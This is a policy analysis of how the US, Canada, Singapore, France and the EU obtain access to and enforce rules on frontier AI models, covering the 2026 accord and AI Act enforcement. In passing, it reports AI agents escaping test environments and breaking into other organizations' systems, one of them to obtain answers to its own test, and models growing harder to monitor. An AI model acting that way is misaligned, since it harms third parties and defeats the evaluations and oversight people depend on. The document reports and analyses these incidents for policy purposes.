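The government's other powers are a stronger reason to think that refusing would hurt a developer. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos before any framework existed. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to a model. Section 3(c) offers little protection against such moves, because it only prevents officials from treating section 3 as a basis for licensing. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal authority intact. A developer might well decide that showing the government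 a model before release is safer than risking an order afterward.

The framework is voluntary under its text, so a developer that refuses to take part breaks no rule, and officials who wanted to punish it would need to find a separate legal power that fits the case. Developers still have to negotiate with a government that can hurt them in other ways, but the evidence does not show that the framework is mandatory in practice.

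### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the US center, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and use, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls, and an independent board committee should oversee all of it. The accord also calls on companies to ensure their models do not hack into or access systems in unintended ways. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which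 models reached beyond their test environments.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord as a turn away from the June order, under which the government would examine models itself.

The companies later agreed to deadlines, which the White House announced after meeting them on 3 December. They would form the internal teams, hire the external auditors and announce a process for introducing internal controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) also reports a weaker commitment, that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by that date to review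 compliance.

The published summaries of the accord and the White House's account of the December meeting describe no role for the US center in the accord. The center's tests might in principle count as external evaluation, but the companies have agreed to hire their auditors, and they cannot hire the center. The AP reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord. In the same article, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role is left for government testing if developers rely on internal teams and outside firms.

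Outside firms cannot fully replace a government tester. The AP notes that developers can limit what such firms see and can stop using them. Developers can do much the same to the center, but it does not depend on their fees and can bring in colleagues with access to classified information.

The accord is voluntary, but it could affect companies that never signed it. Arnold & Porter expects that commitments of this kind may over time shape what people regard as reasonable conduct. This effect is more plausible for the accord than for the testing framework, because anyone can read the accord.

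### Canada, Singapore and France

The Canadian institute's arrangement with OpenAI advanced more slowly than the minister, Evan Solomon, first claimed. Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026) reported that, after a call with Sam Altman on 4 March 2026, Solomon said he would ask the institute to examine OpenAI's model and advise his office. On 10 April he announced full access to the company's protocols, but on 30 April he said this process was not finished. The institute was still working out "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get", according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*, and the talks included sensitive information about algorithms.

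Access to protocols is also different from access to a model. Solomon wanted to understand the threshold at which OpenAI acts on worrying conversations, which he called a "black box". Studying those rules could show why nobody alerted the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, but not what OpenAI's next model can do. Solomon's announcements did not include testing models before release.

The minister, Solomon, said that Altman had agreed to apply new safety standards to past cases. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that a company spokesperson, when asked, described plans to strengthen OpenAI's rules for contacting the police but did not specifically confirm that promise. At that point OpenAI had also not given the government the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT.

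Solomon also said that the government must "first see what's in there before we can regulate". That is a sensible way to write rules, but it gives a company some control over the timetable. Any delay by OpenAI in agreeing on what it would share would also delay Canada's decision about what to require.

The institute has a more settled relationship with Cohere, but their memorandum on research and testing may not include access to models before release. Cohere also hopes to sell to the same government. BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* reported that the company agreed, in a separate, non-binding agreement, to help modernize public services with its technology.

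Canada has joined two other arrangements that involve AI developers but are not testing agreements. In June 2026 Solomon confirmed that the government had joined Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organizations use Mythos to look for security flaws in their own systems (Global News (2026)). Canada joined as a user of the model. In November, Canada and France signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, according to Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The Paris Call is a declaration, and signing it does not commit a developer to give either government a particular model.

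The standing access of the Singapore institute and INESIA is less clear. Singapore had red-teamed a frontier model by 2024, but red-teamers can do a good deal through the interface that paying customers use, and the institute's joint studies of multilingual judging and data leaks do not require unreleased models.

In France, Inria's head complained about withheld model weights, which suggests that at least one of INESIA's four members lacked the access it wanted. Because developers deal with each member separately, a developer could give LNE a model for a commercial test but refuse it to ANSSI. France's plan to attract developers with good tests may work for companies that want a credible certificate, but it offers less to a company that already sells everything it can produce.

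### The limits of consent

The simplest problem with voluntary testing is that developers can refuse it. The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. A partial refusal may be harder to notice. For example, a developer could submit nine models and withhold a tenth model that it expected to do badly. Unless the agreement defined which models it covered, the testers might not learn about the tenth model until its release.

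A developer can also sign an agreement but hand its model over late. This can be almost as useful to it as refusing, because the developer can truthfully say that the government tested its model. The Congressional Research Service says that even the full 30 days under the US order may be too short to find some risks.

Either side can also withdraw or seek new terms. The US center rewrote its first two agreements after a change of government, and a company could ask for new terms after a change of management or an embarrassing result. An institute that expects to need access to a developer's next model may therefore hesitate to publish harsh findings about the current one.

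The last weakness is that the benchmark in the US order measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking might fall below the threshold. The center's own agreements cover biological and chemical risks, but there too the developer has to agree to each extension of the testing.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are even harder to test under these arrangements. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, told the AP that there is still no standard process for testing how safely they act. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way. To find such mistakes, testers need a record of every step, which an agreement to provide a model may not include.

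Agreements tied to a release date also work poorly for models that developers keep for themselves. The US order lets a developer ask about a model still under development, but the access period is counted back from a planned release to trusted partners. A company could use a powerful model in its own research for months without setting a date for such a release.

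## Compelling access to a model: the EU's powers

The European Commission can demand documents and answers from a developer and, under certain conditions, access to the model itself. The AI Office does this work on the Commission's behalf. Since 2 August 2026, it has been illegal for a developer to refuse access to a model if the Commission has followed the AI Act's procedure for demanding it. Developers can legally refuse to show a model to the US center or the Canadian institute.

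### Which models the law reaches

Article 2 of the act, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. American and Chinese developers with European customers therefore have to comply. Chinese companies were among those that received the Commission's first requests for information, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A developer can stay outside the rules by keeping a model off the EU market, but it then gives up its European customers.

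The Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The law presumes systemic risk at a hundred times that amount. Models with an open license are also covered. Some are exempt from some of the documentation duties, Arab48 reports, but those with systemic risk are not.

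A model's release date affects when its developer must comply. The duties on developers began on 2 August 2025 for models that reached the market on or after that day. Developers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027, according to the law firm WSGR, which advises companies to document which deadline applies to each model. In December 2026 the Commission can therefore ask a developer to prove that a model released in autumn 2025 meets the rules, but it would struggle to justify the same demand for a model released in spring 2025. The later deadline will matter less as developers replace their older models.

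### A year of dialogue

From August 2025 to August 2026, developers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. They had to notify it when they knew they were developing one of the most advanced models, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The AI Office received information from them and held "technical compliance dialogues", which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes as talks with developers to improve how they assess and reduce those risks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, calls the supervision of that period very cooperative.

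During that year the AI Office depended on what developers chose to share, much as the four national institutes still do. Anthropic, for instance, offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. But developers knew that this would change in August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had said that they would then have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for model access.

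The dialogues have continued since then. The European Commission calls them a "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough.

### Article 91: requests for information

Article 91 allows the Commission to demand the documents that the act requires developers to keep, and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Developers must also keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, except for some open-source models that do not pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission, developers of models that do pose systemic risk must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Developers should therefore already have much of what the Commission might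 request.

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer or its representative must supply the information. A developer may let its lawyers reply, but it remains responsible for any errors. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before sending the request.

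The first requests were titled "Simple request for information", which might lead a developer to think it could ignore them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the confusion could come from the act's rules on certain AI systems, as opposed to models. Those rules distinguish simple requests from requests by formal decision. A company may decline to answer a simple request about such a system, and risks a fine only if its answer is incorrect or misleading. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models, and its wording obliges the developer to answer. A developer that ignored a request with that title might still argue in court that answering was optional, but the wording of Article 91 weighs against that argument.

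### Article 92: when the AI Office may evaluate a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office may test whether a developer complies with the act if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at EU level, but only in models classed as posing systemic risk. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states but cannot veto the evaluation.

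The office must try documents first if it wants to evaluate a model to check compliance. It can investigate a systemic risk without an earlier request or a suspected breach, so a developer whose paperwork is in order can still face an evaluation. The article mentions a warning from the act's scientific panel as a particular reason to investigate, but does not require one.

Before demanding access, the AI Office may begin a structured dialogue with the developer about its own tests, safeguards and other procedures for reducing risk. The developer can then try to answer the office's questions without giving it access to the model. Because the dialogue is optional for the office, a developer cannot insist on one to gain time.

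### What access can include

The AI Act mentions access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send questions to a model, and through "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August 2026.

Under the regulation, the Commission demands access by a decision that specifies the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. The decision can set minimum speeds too, since a developer could otherwise comply on paper with a connection too slow for thousands of tests. Access may extend to:

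- the model's source code and weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- tools for inspecting and changing the state of the system while testers interact with it;
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

Access to the weights would let testers retrain a model or study its internal workings, which they cannot do through an ordinary API. Employee-level access may be even more useful where safeguards interfere with testing. If a developer's staff use a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, the Commission can ask for that version. The regulation also forbids technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. It does not specify whether a developer must build an unrestricted version if none exists, and a developer could contest such a demand.

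The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of what the testers do, but only as far as is needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer with a full record of the tests could work out what the Commission suspects and train the next version of the model to pass.

All access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. A suspicion that a model can help build a biological weapon might justify a demand for its weights, but a dispute over a missing copyright policy hardly would.

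Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 lets officials enter a developer's premises. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems, including those a developer builds on its own model. For the model itself, the Commission depends on the developer to provide access. A developer could physically withhold it, particularly if its servers are in California, but the Commission could then fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

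### Who carries out the evaluation

The AI Office can run an evaluation itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission may choose these experts through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, or under the EU's ordinary rules for buying services. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which is probably the fastest route.

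When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer, and any contracts the expert has had with the developer under evaluation or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. The Commission must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before.

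The experts must keep business secrets confidential and follow security protocols for as long as they serve. Before appointing them, the Commission must assess whether they have such protocols or can use someone else's. Security matters more here than in most regulatory work because anyone who stole a frontier model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

### The scientific panel's alerts

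The Commission appointed the act's scientific panel in June 2026. Its 60 members serve two-year terms in a personal capacity, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Most work at universities. The panel's rules bar members from any job or contract with an AI developer that could affect their independence.

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

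A majority of the panel's members must vote for an alert, which means at least 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the office two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers or close the matter. The panel can therefore force a prompt decision but cannot order an evaluation. The regulation does not require the office to give reasons for closing an alert.

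The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer that it needs for one of the panel's tasks. A member in charge of the task makes the request with the support of a third of the panel. The AI Office again has two weeks to decide and must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, only that member and the colleagues assigned to the task may see the developer's reply.

Companies that build products on someone else's model can also report suspected breaches by the model's developer to the office, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Because they use the model every day, they may notice problems that outside experts miss. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that there is also a tool for whistleblowers.

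### What a developer can object to, and when

A developer that needs more time can ask for it before the deadline expires. It has to give reasons, and the Commission considers whether a delay would harm the investigation.

The developer can also object to the experts after the Commission appoints them, by arguing that they lack the required independence or expertise. The Commission may end an appointment on this basis if the developer's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves the claim. Nothing in the regulation suspends the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection.

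A developer that thinks a demand for access goes too far can sue the Commission in the EU's General Court, normally within two months. It could argue, for example, that the Commission does not need the weights to answer its question. The developer would still have to provide access while the case continued, unless it persuaded the court to suspend the demand.

The developer gets its fullest right to be heard after the evaluation, if the Commission issues preliminary findings with a view to a fine. It can then see the Commission's file. During the evaluation, it has to rely on the purpose and reasons stated in the Commission's request, so it may not know what evidence prompted the request.

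### Requests since August 2026

The Commission used Article 91 within a month of gaining the power to enforce it. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August 2026 and Mondaq to 29 August. On 1 September, the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). It has not named them. According to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, a spokesman said that these were simple requests for information and that the Commission was still talking to all the companies.

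One set of requests concerned safety and security, including how developers use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. The other concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that the copyright requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed training summaries nor taken part in the informal dialogues. These requests were compulsory and came within weeks of the Commission gaining its powers.

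The safety requests followed several incidents. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to its own test. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organizations' systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* relays a Euronews report that the Commission considered the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

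Virkkunen said on 9 November that the largest developers had answered the first requests and that the AI Office was analyzing their replies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions the previous Friday. Both companies had reported incidents, as the act requires, but the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. This limits any power to request information, because a developer cannot report what it has not noticed.

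The new questions covered every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. The scientific panel contributed some of the questions after a special meeting on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

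As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92 or any qualified alert from the panel. It could have begun an evaluation without announcing it, but public statements suggest it had not. Virkkunen said on 9 November that the first steps are always requests for information and that investigations could follow. An open letter that Uuk summarized later that month urged EU leaders to ensure that evaluations followed the requests.

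The Commission is preparing to test models itself. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) relayed a report that the Commission was building secure test environments for the most advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

### Too few evaluators

The right to demand access is of little use without people who can do the testing. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the AI Office's unit for models with systemic risk as small, and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. The rules on independence make the shortage worse, because a recent contract with a developer counts against an expert, and much of the experience of testing unreleased frontier models comes from working with their developers.

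The AI Office is trying to define who is qualified. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organizations with a proposal for scoring outside evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The proposal concerns the evaluators developers use to meet their own duties under the act, but it could also help the Commission find people for its own evaluations, because both tasks require similar skills and independence from developers.

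The office is also seeking advice on "embedded evaluations", in which outside experts work inside a company over an extended period with access like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026 for a workshop in January, asks how long such access should last, what the experts should see and when a developer may delay publication of their findings. The Commission has had the legal power to demand employee-level access since August, but in late November the office was still working out how best to use such access.

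Confidentiality limits what the public can learn from the EU's use of these powers, as it does under the US testing framework. It also protects developers' designs and may make developers more willing to share sensitive material.

### No approval before release

The AI Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before they release a general-purpose model. Developers must notify the Commission of their most advanced models during development, so it can often know that a model is coming, but it has no standing right to test each one before launch. The US framework does set aside a period for government access before a planned release, but only for developers that volunteer.

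Experts and officials also disagree about how far the Commission's powers reach before a model is released. The act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore doubt the act covers incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal tests. A Commission official said the act can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

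If the official's view is right, the Commission could use its powers on an unreleased model that escaped its test environment, but might have to wait until launch to use them on an equally dangerous model that did not escape. The Commission can block a launch in urgent cases, but only if it already has evidence that on its face shows a breach of the act.

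## Acting on a finding: EU orders and fines

If the AI Office finds that a model is dangerous, the European Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the EU market, and it can fine a developer that refuses. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced an order or fine against any developer of a general-purpose model. The legal texts and the Commission's record under a similar law are therefore the best guide to how a case would proceed.

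In a hypothetical case, the AI Office evaluates a model already on sale in the EU and finds that it can break into well-defended company networks with little human help, and that users can easily get around its safeguards. The developer has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion.

### What the Commission can order

Under the act's rules on corrective measures, which the European Commission's *Article 93* page reproduces, the Commission can request that a developer:

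- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the EU representative that foreign developers must appoint;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The act calls these requests, but a developer that ignores one can be liable to a fine, so they work as orders.

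In the imaginary case, the Commission would probably start by ordering the developer to reduce the risk, perhaps through better filters, closer monitoring of accounts, or limits on who can use the model for security work. It could do so only because the AI Office had tested the model. Even alarming answers to a request for information would not be enough. The Commission therefore cannot yet use this power against OpenAI or Anthropic over their models' break-ins, unless the office has carried out an evaluation without announcing it.

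Article 93 gives the Commission the power to order compliance, but it does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can fine a developer for breaching Article 55, though it would have to evaluate the model or show that a restriction is necessary before ordering the developer to change what it does.

Article 93 allows restriction, withdrawal or recall without an evaluation, as long as the measure is "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect the Commission to explain why a milder step would not have been enough. The act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. By analogy, withdrawing a model would mean no longer supplying it to new customers, and recalling it would mean disabling it for existing ones. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could do both within hours. The developer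 of an open-weight model could stop distributing it but could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

The developer has a right to respond before the Commission imposes a measure. Article 94 extends the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation to model developers (SpringLex, *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model*, 2024). Under that regulation, an authority must state its exact grounds and normally give a company at least 10 working days to be heard. In an urgent case, it can act first and hear the company afterward.

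### Commitments instead of an order

The AI Office may also start a structured dialogue before the Commission requests a measure. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk during this dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by offering to change their behavior, without the Commission finding that they broke the law.

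Such a deal could benefit both sides in the imaginary case. The developer would keep its model on the market and help design the remedy, while the Commission would get a change within weeks or months and avoid a lawsuit. But the Commission might accept a vague promise to "strengthen safeguards", which would be nearly impossible to enforce. It could easily check a promise that the safeguards would be bypassed in less than 1% of attempts in specified tests.

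If the developer breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen proceedings it has closed. It is less certain that the Commission could fine the developer for the breach alone, because the act's list of grounds for a fine does not mention commitments. The list does include failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, so the Commission would have to argue that a binding commitment counts as such a measure, or prove that the developer also infringed the act in some other way.

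### Interim measures

The European Commission may want to stop a launch before it has finished evaluating a model. It can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market, before it opens proceedings under Article 5(3) of Regulation 2026/1755, its procedural rules from July 2026. It must show that the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It must also have evidence that on its face shows an infringement, so it could not use this power against a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule.

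The AI Act does not give the Commission a clear legal basis for interim measures. Articles 93 and 101 do not mention them. The implementing regulation cites as its basis Article 92(6), on arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6), on arrangements and safeguards for proceedings that may lead to a fine. An order that blocks a product before any such proceedings exist is hard to describe as an arrangement for them. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has an article on interim measures. A developer could argue that the legislature therefore left this power out of the AI Act deliberately, and that the Commission cannot use an implementing regulation to add to a law.

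In response, the Commission could cite the 1980 *Camera Care* case, in which the Court of Justice accepted that it could order interim measures in competition cases, although the competition regulation did not then mention them. The court reasoned that the Commission's power to end infringements might otherwise come too late to be useful. The Commission could add that the AI Act already allows it to restrict a model, and that the market surveillance rules applied by Article 94 provide for measures too urgent for a prior hearing. These arguments might succeed, but it would be safer for the Commission to present an urgent order as a restriction under Article 93. That would also make the order easier to enforce, since the act does not list disobeying an interim measure as a separate ground for a fine.

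### From opening proceedings to a decision

The Commission opens formal proceedings when it is considering a fine. It can request information, evaluate a model or order a measure without them. In the imaginary case, it might open proceedings because the developer ignored an order to improve its safeguards, or because the evaluation showed that the developer had never assessed the risk properly.

The Commission then sends the developer its preliminary findings. It must allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes, and it can ignore anything that arrives late. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing, which companies can request in EU competition cases. Three weeks is a short time to answer a technical case about a frontier model, so the developer would probably ask for an extension.

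At this stage the developer can also ask for the Commission's file. It receives every document that the preliminary findings mention, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Normally, a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see unredacted versions, but they cannot show them to the developer. This matters if the evidence includes a rival's complaint or another company's test results. The developer cannot see the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel, so it may not learn how the panel's members disagreed about its model.

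If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings. It can reopen them if the developer gave it incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. A developer whose case is closed therefore has reason to keep checking its model after updates.

### How large a fine can be

Under the act's penalty rules, which the European Commission's *Article 101* page reproduces, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently:

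- infringed the relevant provisions of the act;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

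| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |

The developer in the imaginary case could therefore pay up to €1.2 billion. The ceiling is proportionally much higher for small companies. For a startup with a turnover of €20 million, €15 million is three-quarters of a year's revenue.

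Article 101(1) sets the same maximum fine for all four grounds, so a company that hides a bad test result risks as large a fine as one that breaks the rules on safety. Writing in Lawfare in May 2026, Christoph gave a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access, but those figures match a different article of the act, on misleading information given to national authorities and certification bodies. For the developer with €40 billion in turnover, Christoph's figures would give a maximum of €400 million, compared with €1.2 billion under Article 101(1). The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises developers to set up legal review and accuracy checks for their answers in advance.

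Fines are likely to be well below the ceiling. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. It must also consider any commitments the developer made under Article 93 or in a code of practice.

The act is less clear about developers that keep refusing. Article 101's rules for setting amounts mention "periodic penalty" payments, which grow for as long as a company disobeys, but the sentence that grants the Commission its power mentions only fines. If the Commission cannot charge by the day, a developer earning several billion euros a year from a model might decide to pay the fine and keep selling. The Commission could then start another case, but it would have to repeat the procedure.

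### Time limits and the courts

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if it continues, from the day it ends. Each request for information, request for access, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years. If an infringement ended on 1 March 2027 and the Commission sent a request in June 2030, it would have until June 2035 to impose a fine. Further requests could extend that deadline, but not beyond 1 March 2037. Time during which the EU courts are reviewing a decision does not count. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and it can extend that period by taking steps to enforce payment.

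A developer can challenge a fine in the General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The EU courts have "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine, which means they can cancel, reduce or increase it. If a developer challenged an order to restrict a model, the court would review whether the Commission acted lawfully and could annul the order, but would not design a different remedy.

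A developer could also dispute when the infringement happened. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, shortly before the Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August. OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot punish earlier conduct. The Commission's best reply would be that the infringement was inadequate risk assessment, which continued after that date.

### The record under the Digital Services Act

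The Digital Services Act is the closest precedent for how quickly such cases move, because the Commission enforces it directly against the largest platforms. The duties for these platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X that December. It then opened cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but Christoph notes that none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year.

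The first fine, €120 million for X, came in December 2025, two years after the Commission opened the case. The Commission fined Temu €200 million in May 2026, about 19 months after proceedings began. Two months later it fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest of the three penalties listed in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026). The AliExpress case began in March 2024, according to *EU fines AliExpress $628M for failing to curb illegal products* (Pala, 2026), so it took 28 months. If the Commission opened a case against an AI developer in January 2027 and worked at the same pace, a fine would come between August 2028 and May 2029.

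By then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times. A fine could still deter later infringements, but only an earlier order, commitment or voluntary change could make the original model safer.

The Commission can also fine a company after accepting its commitments. The year before it fined AliExpress, it accepted the company's proposals on several shortcomings but warned that it might still punish others (FashionUnited's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros for selling prohibited products*). After the fine, AliExpress had three months to submit plans for complying, under threat of periodic fines. Temu also had to submit an action plan while contesting its own fine, and the Commission backed that plan in October 2026 (Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026)).

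AI cases could move faster than these because the AI Office supervises relatively few frontier developers and has been talking to them since 2025. They could also move more slowly, because proving that a developer badly assessed the risk of an agent escaping is harder than proving that a platform sold unsafe toys, and because the AI Office has less experience and fewer people than the team enforcing the Digital Services Act.

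The Commission can also use the Digital Services Act against AI on large platforms. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over Grok, the platform's AI tool, after manipulated sexual images appeared on X, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission cannot use this Act against a model that a developer sells only to businesses.

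### Proceedings against AI developers so far

By 4 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings under the AI Act against any developer of a general-purpose model. In October it was requesting information, but some news reports already described it as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. One of these reports, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), relayed a Euronews article.

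On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Those replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

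Bloomberg's sources also said the Commission could avoid the act's exemption for research and testing by arguing that the infringement was the failure to assess the risk properly, whatever the model was doing when it escaped. KultureGeek points to Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from development as well as from use. This argument is stronger than treating the break-in itself as the infringement, but no court has tested it.

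The remaining developers have heard less from the Commission. Virkkunen said in October that the safety requests had gone to about 10 companies with the most advanced models and the copyright requests to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. This suggests that Mondaq's figure of more than 30 for the copyright requests alone was the total for both kinds. The Commission also sent the companies guidance on how outside evaluations should work, so it was using its first requests partly to explain what it expects.

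### How quickly to use the powers

The Commission has good reason to be cautious while the law is uncertain. If it lost its first case over the research exemption or interim measures, every developer would know the limits of its powers, and repairing the law could take years. A carefully prepared case is more likely to survive in court. The AI Office also says that most relevant developers have signed the code of practice and are implementing it, so it can work with them through the code before it turns to penalties.

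Early fines might also discourage openness. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents themselves, and other companies may disclose less if doing so leads to a fine. Developers must report serious incidents by law and can be fined for misleading answers, which limits this risk, but the Commission has few ways to discover an incident that nobody reports.

American retaliation is another risk. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a competition law for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission may reasonably want to start with its strongest case, but avoiding American developers altogether would exempt most of the companies whose models prompted the rules.

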